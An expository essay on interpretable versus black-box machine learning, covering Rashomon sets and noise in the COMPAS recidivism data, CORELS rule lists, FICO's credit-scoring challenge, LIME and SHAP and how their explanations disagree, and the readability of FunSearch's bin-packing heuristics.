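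Measuring the set is also difficult. The theorem about ĝ depends on errors on future cases, which nobody can observe. Even on training data, the usual classes contain far too many models to count, so Semenova and colleagues sampled decision trees seven levels deep as a stand-in, on 38 data sets. Where the ratios were largest, five different algorithms had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another. But even these ratios were only about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. A random draw of 500 models would have no realistic chance of including one from the set, so the table above illustrates the reasoning but doesn't give a probability for real data. The study's margin of five percentage points was also loose. For the Broward defendants, it would allow 345 more wrong predictions.

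As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different algorithms. If the results are similar, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. Different algorithms give very similar results on the Broward records.

### Noise and rearrest

Similar results are common for data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcomes. Rearrest within two years is a noisy outcome. Two 30-year-olds with identical records may have different outcomes because one finds a job, or because the police catch only one of them.

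Noise can enlarge the Rashomon set. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 13%, and the margin is two percentage points, so the second model is outside the set. If each outcome then flips at random with probability 0.2, an error rate of e becomes 0.2 + 0.6e. The two error rates rise to 26% and 27.8%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, which puts the second model inside the set.

Semenova and colleagues also add a step to the argument that noise leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is near-best, so an even simpler model may do as well. On 19 data sets, they found that this fraction fell as the class grew more complex. In another experiment, they added noise by reversing up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets, and the number of near-best trees rose on average. The COMPAS data were among the noisier sets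 before any outcomes were reversed and had more near-best trees than the cleaner sets. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of near-best models rests mostly on experiments like these, without tight mathematical bounds.

Rudin restated the argument in 2025 with both of its conditions, that there is enough noise and that simple functions can approximate complex ones well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a contrasting case, in which a complicated function determines every outcome without noise.

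I think this makes the tie in Broward County weaker evidence for simple models than it first appears. Noise makes every model less accurate and narrows the gaps between them, so a complex model has little to gain over a simple one. The amount of noise also depends on what the records include. If courts knew who had found work, some of the noise would become a pattern, and a more complex model might use it better.

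### The cost of finding the best short list

A good simple model can be hard to find even when one probably exists. A collaborator of Rudin spent months trying to build a medical points score by hand, adding, dropping and rounding terms. For the rearrest data, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, and there are roughly 25 billion ways to pick five of them in order.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

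share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct about 31 of the 6,217 training records to improve a list's score. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and abandons those that cannot beat the best list found so far. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.350, and the first three rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all records. Later rules cannot undo those errors, so every list that begins with these three rules scores at least 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, and CORELS can discard them all without evaluating them.

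On the rearrest data, the algorithm found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no better one existed. The proof covers only the training records and lists made from the given conditions. It also depends on shortcuts in the search. When Angelino and colleagues switched one of them off, the search ran for more than two hours and used up the memory they had allowed. The search also takes longer when the best list has more rules. On records of police stops in New York, it took 0.6 seconds when the best list had two rules, 70 seconds when it had three, and 27 minutes when it had six to ten.

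### Images, sound and text

All of this assumes that each input means something on its own. A judge can understand a rule about prior offences, but nobody can make sense of a rule about the brightness of one pixel in a photograph or a single sample from a sound recording. Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels would be pointless, but she claims that researchers can build *some* interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

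Her example is the prototype network, which Chen, Li and others developed by adding a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head or feathers of a blue jay. For a new picture, the network measures how closely its parts resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The network classified one picture as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resembled those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Because these comparisons are part of the calculation, they accurately show how the network reached its answer, which a separate explanation may not.

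By 2019, prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, though harder to train. They are much less transparent than a rule list. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, and the layers that compute it are as hard to follow as those in the original black box. Prototype networks support a weaker claim than CORELS does, because only the last step of their reasoning is readable.

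### Equal accuracy, different predictions

When a Rashomon set is large, the prediction for a person can also depend on which model is used. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the list with three rules predicts rearrest because he is young and male, but the list that uses only age and prior offences predicts that he will not be rearrested. Both lists are about as accurate as COMPAS.

Semenova and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement by comparing every pair of distinct sets of predictions that near-best models make, and averaging the share of people on whom the two differ. If L̂ is the error of the best model, the average is at most

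2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ.

With a margin of one point, the limit on disagreement is 47% when the best model is wrong for a third of people and 8% when it is wrong for only 2%. Actual disagreement may be far lower, but the noise that allows a simple model to be nearly as accurate as the best one also allows such models to make different predictions about the same person.

Rudin considers the choice an advantage because experts can pick whichever accurate model they find easiest to understand or most acceptable on other grounds. That is reasonable when a hospital or power company is choosing a model for its own use. But the 19-year-old has no say in which list the court adopts, and the court has no good reason to prefer one list to the other on accuracy. His lawyer can at least read both lists and object to the rule that counts his age and sex against him.

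## Explained and readable models for scoring credit applicants

American lenders must give applicants their reasons for refusing a loan, but they can keep the scoring model secret, and the reasons alone may not help the applicant much. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two messages that the same person might receive from a credit rating agency. One congratulates them on using little of their available credit and says lower is better. The other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can make them look risky. Without the calculation behind the score, the person cannot tell whether opening another account would help.

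### The 2018 challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit (loans secured on the borrower's house). Each application came with 23 inputs from credit bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half of the borrowers fell that far behind.

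FICO asked for a black-box model and explanations of it, both as a whole and for individual applicants. The predictions also had to move in a sensible direction as several of the inputs changed. For example, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk.

Most entrants did as FICO asked, but a team based mainly at Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that they chose a readable model because each of the 23 inputs already meant something on its own, and Rudin expects simple models to match complex ones on such data. They admitted that FICO might prefer a secret formula, and that they had perhaps responded more to the needs of FICO's customers than to those of FICO itself.

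Their model divides the 23 inputs into ten groups, called subscales, of one to four related inputs each. One covers missed payments and another the length of the credit history. Within a subscale, each input earns points according to the range it falls in. The simplest subscale has a single input, an external risk estimate that combines other risk markers, where a higher number means a safer borrower:

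| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The training algorithm learns the steps between the rows. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768 points, one below 76 adds another 0.595, and so on. The algorithm cannot use negative steps, so a worse estimate never lowers the predicted risk.

Each subscale converts its points into its own probability of default. For an applicant in the top row, the external estimate alone gives 81.9%. The second layer then combines the ten probabilities r₁ to r₁₀ into a final one:

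risk = σ( b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights α cannot be negative either. The model has the same form as a small neural network, but each of its units is a small credit score with a name. In an ordinary network, every input usually feeds every unit of the first layer, and nobody can say what a unit stands for. For one demonstration applicant, whose final risk was 95.2%, missed payments added 1.973 to the sum in brackets and the length of the credit history added 1.947.

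### How accurate the readable model was, and how the judges scored it

Chen and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested each method on every part in turn. They trained the competing methods twice, once on the original inputs and once on the yes-or-no inputs they had made for their own model, such as "external risk estimate below 71".

| Method | AUC, yes-or-no inputs | AUC, original inputs |
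|---|---|---|
| Two-layer readable model | 0.806 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Single tree (CART) | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The AUC of the readable model varied by about 0.025 between the ten parts, so its lead over XGBoost and this neural network is too small to be meaningful. A tie is enough to support the team's argument, and is expected when many models are almost equally good. Converting the inputs mattered more than the choice of method. It raised the AUC of every competitor in the table, including the neural network's, which rose by 0.05.

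The black boxes may not have performed as well as they could. The random forest scored lower than a single tree, whereas Breiman's forests beat single trees on all ten of his data sets, so an expert in random forests might have achieved a better score. But XGBoost and the neural network only matched plain logistic regression, which suggests that these records contain little that only a more complex method could find.

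The entrants did not know in advance how the judges would score them. According to Chen and colleagues, the organisers gave the judges partial explanations for four applicants and had them work out what the model would predict. The judges could not use the interactive displays that entrants had built. They also could not check whether an explanation matched its model, so a simple but wrong explanation could have scored well.

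FICO then did its own evaluation, ranked the readable model first and gave the team its Recognition Award. This account comes from the team, which does not know what criteria FICO used. The award is evidence that a credit-scoring company valued a readable model when it had the choice, but it does not show that the model's explanations were better than the others.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

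LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used tools for explaining a black box after the fact. In their general form, they need no access to its inner workings, only the ability to run it on any record. For example, suppose a black box has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant recently missed a payment and whether their card balance is close to the limit.

| Applicant | Predicted risk of default |
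|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% |
| High balance only | 20% |
| Missed payment only | 30% |
| Both problems | 80% |

An applicant with both problems wants to know why the model gave her 80%.

LIME makes many altered copies of her record, runs the black box on each and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum. Copies that resemble her record count for more. With two yes-or-no inputs only four records are possible. If each change halves a copy's weight, the best fit, in percentage points, is

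risk ≈ −8 + 47 × (missed payment) + 37 × (high balance).

LIME's simple model gives 76% for the applicant, close to the black box's 80%. It is less accurate for people who differ more from her, and gives an impossible −8% for someone with neither problem. The model is only meant to be accurate near the case it explains.

SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. While an input is hidden, SHAP averages over the values it takes in the data. The size of each change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages the changes over all orders.

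If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average prediction is 35%. Revealing only the missed payment raises it to 55%, the average of 30% and 80%. Revealing only the high balance raises it to 50%, the average of 20% and 80%.

| Order | Missed payment adds | High balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 55 − 35 = 20 | 80 − 55 = 25 |
| High balance first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 35 = 15 |
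| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 20 |

If v stands for the prediction when only the listed inputs are known, the value for input 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [ v(1) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(1, 2) − v(2) ].

The values always add up to the prediction, here 35 + 25 + 20 = 80. With FICO's 23 inputs, calculating the values exactly for an arbitrary model would require computing v for more than eight million combinations. SHAP therefore usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

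LIME gives the missed payment 47 and SHAP gives it 25. Neither is wrong, because LIME's figure is a slope near this applicant, while SHAP's is a share of the gap between her and the average applicant. She probably needs a different figure, which is how far her predicted risk would fall if she paid down her card. It would fall from 80% to 30%, or by 50 points, but LIME gives the balance 37 and SHAP gives it 20.

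### Why the explanations can mislead

Rudin's basic objection is that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be the same model, so the lender could use it and drop the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong or incomplete somewhere. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a lender tells one applicant that she has too many open accounts but approves another who has just as many.

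The objection is correct, but it doesn't establish how often explanations go wrong or by how much. The Duke team also offers short summaries of its own model. For example, the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is at most 63 and whose balances are at least 73% of their limits. This summary is accurate but leaves out most of the calculation. Most applicants wouldn't read even a readable model with 23 inputs unless it were shortened.

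Different explanation tools also disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen two explanations of the same prediction conflict. One recalled a refused loan where one tool showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. Twenty-four said that importance values from different tools are not directly comparable, so by a conflict they meant different top inputs, a different order of inputs or opposite signs for the same input.

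Krishna and colleagues then compared six tools on the same predictions. These were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that measure how the prediction responds to small changes in each input. In one test, they trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS's high or low ratings from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of tools, the two tools' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because each record has 20 inputs to rank. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so the tools may be least consistent for the models that most need explaining. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

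Two tools can disagree without either describing the model wrongly, as LIME's 47 and SHAP's 25 illustrate, but the user has no good way of choosing between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or said they had no way of resolving the conflict. A lender could report whichever explanation sounds best.

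*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the tools' explanations agree more, with a setting for how much agreement to require. But two explanations can agree and both be wrong. The lender would also no longer be training the model for accuracy alone, and being able to do that is part of the reason for explaining a model afterwards.

A lender may even want its explanations to mislead. According to Krishna and colleagues, Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can produce unstable explanations and are open to deliberate attacks, including ones that make a biased model look fair. Both tools run the model on altered records, many of which describe impossible people, such as someone whose newest account is older than their oldest. A dishonest lender could write software that recognises such records and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring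 real applicants by where they live. This matters most to a regulator or a refused applicant, since a lender checking its own model has no reason to mislead itself.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on tools that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A tool is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. For moderately flexible classes of model, including neural networks, such a tool can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The paper applies this result to describing the model's behaviour near one case, finding inputs it should not be using, and advising people how to change an unfavourable decision.

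The invented lender shows how this can happen. A second black box might predict 50% for applicants with neither problem, 0% for a high balance alone, 10% for a missed payment alone and 80% for both. The average is again 35%, and the Shapley values for the applicant with both problems are again 25 and 20. If the lender refuses anyone above 40% and she solves both problems, she gets the loan under the first model, which now predicts 10%, but not under the second, which predicts 50%. She could not have known from the SHAP explanation which model the lender was using, because both models give the same one.

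The theorem shows only that these tools can fail. The second black box is also absurd, because an applicant's risk rises when she clears her last problem. FICO's rule about sensible directions would forbid this. Under that rule, the same SHAP values would imply a risk of at most 17% for someone with neither problem, and the advice to solve both would be sound. Restricting a black box can make its explanations more reliable, even if the model is still too complicated to read.

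Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that, once the task is clear, running the model many times can work better than a complicated explanation tool. To find out whether paying down her credit card would help, the applicant needs someone to change the balance entered for it and run the model again.

### What a lender keeps by explaining a black box

Explaining a model after it is trained does not change its accuracy, so a lender whose black box is more accurate than every readable model keeps all of that extra accuracy. The lender can also switch from boosted trees to a neural network without changing how it explains decisions, or examine a model it bought from another firm without seeing the model's internal workings.

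Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a preprint from September, tried to measure how much the explanations leave out. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, the model's predictions should be recoverable from it. For each input, they sorted the training cases into 20 bins by value and averaged the SHAP contributions within each bin to get a curve. To predict a new case, they added up the curves' values for its inputs. They treated LIME the same way, after converting its slopes into contributions. They fitted nothing except an overall level, so that a learning algorithm could not make up for a poor explanation.

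The study used 13 public data sets, four kinds of black-box model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), and 20 random splits into training and test data. AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome, which eight of the data sets have.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
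| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that these results tend to count against Rudin's position. The readable additive model had an AUC 0.017 lower than the black box, while the SHAP explanations carried almost as much information about the outcomes as the additive model did. They argue that a user of the black box therefore gets the higher accuracy and still learns nearly everything the additive model could have shown.

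The 0.017 drop in performance is real on these data, but it is probably slightly inflated because the additive model had one curve per input and no terms for pairs of inputs. Caruana's pneumonia model, which had ten such terms, performed as well as boosted trees.

A larger difficulty is that the explanations leave out what makes the black box more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer attribute its lead to interactions between inputs, like the one between age and cancer in the pneumonia data, which separate curves miss. In the invented example, a missed payment alone adds 20 points to the lowest risk of 10%, and a high balance alone adds 10. Together these would give the applicant, who has both, a risk of 40%, but her risk is 80% because the combination adds another 40 points. SHAP's total for her is right, but it divides those 40 points between the two inputs without showing that their effects depend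 on each other. An applicant whom only the black box would refuse is likely to have an unusual combination of inputs, and the explanation is least informative in such cases.

Predicting outcomes is also an easier test than reproducing the black box's predictions. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictions with the black box's own, SHAP reached an R² of 0.80 and LIME 0.54, so the SHAP version missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. This R² is more relevant than accuracy in predicting outcomes when explaining a refusal, because the applicant has a right to know why this particular model refused her.

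None of the 13 data sets concerns credit. They cover subjects such as wine quality, spam and heart disease, and the largest has 8,192 rows. Selbæk and Hammer left out a credit data set because it consisted mostly of yes-or-no columns, for which all curves look alike. They also dropped a data set because one black box's reconstructions on it were so bad that they dominated the averages. Their measure does not assess whether a person could understand the explanation, and they acknowledge that a tool could score well and still be useless if it spread its information over forty inputs.

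### Whether people understand readable models better

Both sides tend to assume that people understand a readable model better than an explained black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two groups of 168 people. One group worked in education and saw models that predict which students will fail. The other worked in property and saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000.

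Each participant used one black box and one readable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP diagrams, and the readable model was either a linear regression or a decision tree. For each model, participants received a list of the inputs that mattered most overall, then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important input.

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and readable models on either task, but the kind of model within each category mattered. People best predicted the output of the black box without SHAP in education and the black box with SHAP in housing. Decision trees did worst on the second task because many people picked the question at the top of the tree, whether or not it mattered most. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing, possibly because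 there was more to read.

Bell and colleagues also found no consistent trade-off in accuracy. In both housing and education, the best black box was right for 89% of cases and the best readable model for 88%. They then counted only the highest-scoring quarter of cases, which is as many as a tax office with few inspectors could check. Of these cases, 85% of the best black box's picks in housing were correct, against 78% for the best readable model. In education, the figure was 77% for both.

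The study is good evidence that giving someone a tree or a formula does not automatically help them, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Participants made one prediction per model and spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove there is none. Bell and colleagues also concede that the second task was badly designed, because it showed people a particular case but asked about the model as a whole, and some participants answered about the case.

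Understanding a model also has uses other than predicting its output. The doctors who found the asthma rule were looking for mistakes in the model, and nobody in Bell's study had to look for any.

### What a lender would have to measure

A lender choosing between the two approaches needs to know how much money a black box would save. Supporters of each approach should build the best model they can from the same records and test it on later borrowers. The lender should then compare losses from default at the same number of approvals rather than AUC, since a small difference in AUC could be worth a lot to a large bank and nothing to a small one. A lender also sees repayment records only for people it lent to, much as the pneumonia records showed only how patients fared under the care they received, so a fair test would need to include loans to some people the current model would refuse.

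The lender also needs to know how often its stated reasons are right. It could take a sample of refused applicants, change each record as the explanation suggests, run the model again and count how many would now get the loan. The Duke model should get the same test, using the short list of reasons an applicant would receive. For the demonstration applicant with a 95.2% risk, that list has four entries, and two concern the same input, the average age of the accounts.

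The strongest claim for readable models is that they help staff find faults, but none of these studies measured how well each approach does this. A lender could plant known errors in both kinds of model, such as a predicted risk that falls after a missed payment, and count how many its analysts find in a day. Existing scores for the quality of explanations are no substitute for such a test. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions usually scored higher than the originals on two common measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on a few inputs.

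On FICO's data, readable models were as accurate as black boxes. A lender with similar records would therefore gain no measurable accuracy from a black box and would need another reason to use one, such as keeping its formula from competitors. If a black box reduces losses, the lender has to weigh the savings against the harm from wrong reasons for refusals and undetected faults, much of which falls on refused applicants.

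## Packing rules and multiplication schemes found by program search

A lender can choose between a readable model and a black box. Program search does not offer that choice, because it always returns computer code. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the code, but they may not be able to tell why it works.

The best-known example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, claimed that the programs it discovers "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". Two French researchers later examined FunSearch's programs for packing items into bins. They could explain one program from its code but had to study another by experiment, and they developed a simpler rule that packs slightly better than either.

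### How FunSearch finds a program

FunSearch needs a function that scores candidate programs and a skeleton program with one part left open. For bin packing, the skeleton takes the items one at a time and puts each in the bin with the highest priority. FunSearch rewrites only the few lines that calculate the priorities. It starts from a simple version and repeats these steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of those lines, favouring versions that are short and score well.
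2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with nothing under it.
3. The language model writes the third version.
4. An evaluator runs the new version on a set of test problems. It discards versions that run too long or give invalid answers, and combines the scores of the others, for example by averaging them.
5. FunSearch stores the new version with its score.

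FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups. Every four hours it clears the weaker half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the surviving groups, so that the whole search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The published results took about a million samples from Codey, a Google language model trained to write code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think Codey made little use of what each problem was about, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

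The FunSearch paper's claim about interpretability compares a program with the object it generates. One of FunSearch's results is a set of 237,984 vectors, and a program of a few lines that produces the set is easier to read than the full list. FunSearch also tends to produce readable programs, because it favours short ones and because a language model trained on human code tends to write similar code. Even so, a person who can read a program may not be able to explain why it scores well.

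In one case, reading a program led to new mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, that has no three points in a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other also count. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, but nobody knows the exact value of C. FunSearch found a program that builds a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, which raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program, they noticed that it handled its 12 coordinates in four groups of three, and they confirmed that the recipe had a matching symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to recipes with this kind of symmetry, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The proven upper bound is still 2.756.

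Symmetric recipes are a subset of all possible recipes, so the best symmetric recipe cannot beat the best recipe overall. Restricting the search to symmetric recipes still helped because no computer can try every recipe, and the smaller search let FunSearch work with 24 coordinates instead of 12. The inequality between F and G in the first section does not account for the limits of a finite search or finite data.

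### A packing rule with an obvious purpose

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called BestFit puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least free space. Another, FirstFit, uses the first bin with enough room.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the number of bins each rule used with a theoretical minimum. On the smallest of four standard benchmarks, BestFit used 5.81% more bins than the minimum and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. On the largest, BestFit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more.

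Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analysed this rule, which they call c12. FunSearch had developed it on 20 sets of 120 items, with whole-number sizes drawn evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The rule looks only at how much free space a bin would have left after taking the item:

| Space left after adding the item | Priority |
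|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 45, 52 and 70 units free. The item would leave 5, 12 or 30 units, so c12 gives the bins priorities of 2, 0.95 and 0.99. BestFit and c12 both choose the first bin. If the first bin were full, BestFit would choose the second and c12 the third. If the third were full too, c12 would start a new bin, which also has a priority of 0.99, rather than leave a gap of 12 in the second.

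This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20. Nothing can fit in a gap of 12, whereas a gap of 30 has room for an item of size 20 to 30. A gap of 21 has room only for items of size 20 or 21, two of the 81 possible sizes.

An empty bin is always available, so c12 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. The different priorities it assigns to gaps in that range have no effect, and Herrmann and Pallez found that five of the code's eleven branches can be removed. They also wrote a simplified version that uses BestFit for small gaps and FirstFit for gaps above 21. On 1,000 sets of 500 items, it used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by one bin in the rest.

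Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the strategy in their paper, so their claim about interpretability is fairly well supported for c12. Herrmann and Pallez added that starting new bins early helps only if enough items arrive later to fill them. With fewer than 90 items, BestFit did better on average.

### A short rule that is hard to explain

FunSearch developed another rule, c14, for bins that hold 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly a bell-shaped curve centred near 40. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, such distributions resemble many real scheduling problems. With 100,000 items, c14 used only 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for BestFit, so no other rule, readable or not, could use more than 0.03% fewer bins than c14.

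The code has four lines, which Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, reproduced in a talk. The first line gives every bin i a score:

scoreᵢ = (bᵢ − m)² / s + bᵢ² / s² + bᵢ² / s³.

Here s is the size of the item, bᵢ is the free space in bin i, and m is the most free space in any bin, which is 100 while some bin is empty. The second line makes the score negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. The third subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list:

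priorityᵢ = scoreᵢ − scoreᵢ₋₁.

The fourth line returns the result. The success of c14 depends on the subtraction in the third line, which has no apparent connection with packing. Without it, c14 would start a new bin for almost every item that had no exact fit, which would waste a lot of space.

To see how odd this is, suppose an item of size 40 arrives when bin A has 45 units free, bin B has 70, and all the others are empty.

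| Bin | Score before the subtraction | Priority if A comes before B | Priority if B comes before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (45 free) | −76.9 | −76.9 | −51.3 |
| B (70 free) | −25.6 | 51.3 | −25.6 |
| First empty bin | −6.4 | 19.2 | 70.5 |

c14 puts the item into B if A comes first in the list but starts a new bin if B comes first, even though the bins and the item are the same in both cases. A person can do all of this arithmetic without understanding why it is a good way to pack.

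Herrmann and Pallez made progress only by watching what c14 did. It gives a bin high priority if the bin is nearly empty or the one before it is nearly full, which reminded them of WorstFit, a rule that puts each item in the part-filled bin with the most room. They compared the two rules item by item on 50,000 items. When neither rule started a new bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often started a new bin where WorstFit would have used a part-filled one. In those cases, the item would usually have left less than about 20 units of space in the part-filled bin.

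They could now describe roughly what c14 does. If an item fits a bin exactly, it goes there. Otherwise it goes in the emptiest part-filled bin, provided that more than about 20 units would be left. If no bin qualifies, it goes in a new one. c14 has the same purpose as c12, since only 8.4% of these items are smaller than 20 units, so a smaller gap would probably stay empty.

The code neither contains the number 20 nor computes it. Whether c14 picks an old bin over an empty one depends on how full the bins before them in the list are. The threshold describes how c14 behaves with the mix of bins that these items usually produce. In the last column of the table above, c14 departs from this pattern by starting a new bin although the item would have left 30 units in B. Herrmann and Pallez say that their description differs noticeably from what c14 does.

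They conclude that c14 is not interpretable, but this depends on the definition. They quote Kim's, under which a user must be able to predict a method's results, and anyone with a calculator can predict where c14 will put the next item. But they then ask whether a reader of the code could have predicted that c14 would beat BestFit, which is much harder. By Lipton's levels, c14 with a handful of bins is simulatable, though it lacks an explanation of why it succeeds. They also conclude that their analysis was no different from what a complete black box would have required, which is slightly too strong because the formula pointed them towards WorstFit.

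A later system, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), has the language model develop a plain-language description of each idea alongside the code. Its best rule for the same items does not depend on neighbouring bins, but it combines exponentials and square roots, and Herrmann and Pallez still found it hard to explain. The comments in the code don't help much. According to one, a term penalises large bins, but the term adds 0.8 to the priority of bins with a lot of room and only 0.3 to the priority of others. Such comments can sound sensible and still be wrong, as can the explanations of credit models in the previous section.

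### Two thresholds instead of a formula

Once they knew what c12 and c14 had in common, Herrmann and Pallez could write it down directly. Their rule has two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it in the bin where it leaves the least.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin where it would leave at least b units.
3. If there is no such bin, start a new one.

When several bins qualify in the second step, the version called ab-FirstFit uses the first, and ab-WorstFit uses the emptiest.

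| Items | Best two-threshold rule | Fewer bins than FunSearch's rule | Fewer bins than BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | ab-FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

These are average differences. A set of 500 items from the uniform distribution needs at least about 200 bins, and 0.71% of that is between one and two bins.

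Herrmann and Pallez chose the thresholds for each distribution by trying many pairs on simulated items, and reported the results of the best pair. They do not mention testing this pair on separate items, so the results may be slightly too favorable. The effect is probably small, because a rule with only two whole-number thresholds can be fitted to few chance features of a sample, and several other pairs did about as well. It might explain part of the lead over c14, but probably not the lead over BestFit. The safest conclusion is that the simple rules match FunSearch's and clearly beat BestFit.

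Herrmann and Pallez ran all their experiments, including the tuning, in a few minutes on a laptop. In their talk, they gave a way to set the thresholds a and b without search. For items spread evenly between x and y, a is about a third of x and b is x + 1. With items from 20 to 100, this gives about 7 and 21, the values in c12. Someone who understands why c12 works can therefore write a good rule for a new range of sizes with a short hand calculation.

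The simplest rule in this case is also the best, which seems to contradict the idea that the most accurate method is the hardest to understand. But Herrmann and Pallez found that rule last, by studying c12 and c14, and they concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. They compare this knowledge to having an oracle.

The machine might have contributed less if people had worked harder on the problem beforehand. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on either distribution and suspect that nobody had considered them important. They therefore object to calling the rules a mathematical discovery. Their objection applies only to bin packing, not to the cap set results.

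### Rules that fail on other problems

A packing rule that does well on one distribution may do badly on others. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) describe an arms race in which researchers rush to show that their new packing rules are better. They tested, on a broad range of benchmarks, rules written by language models and found that most did not generalise well, whereas simple existing rules did. They doubt that the gains from specialised rules always justify the resources spent finding them.

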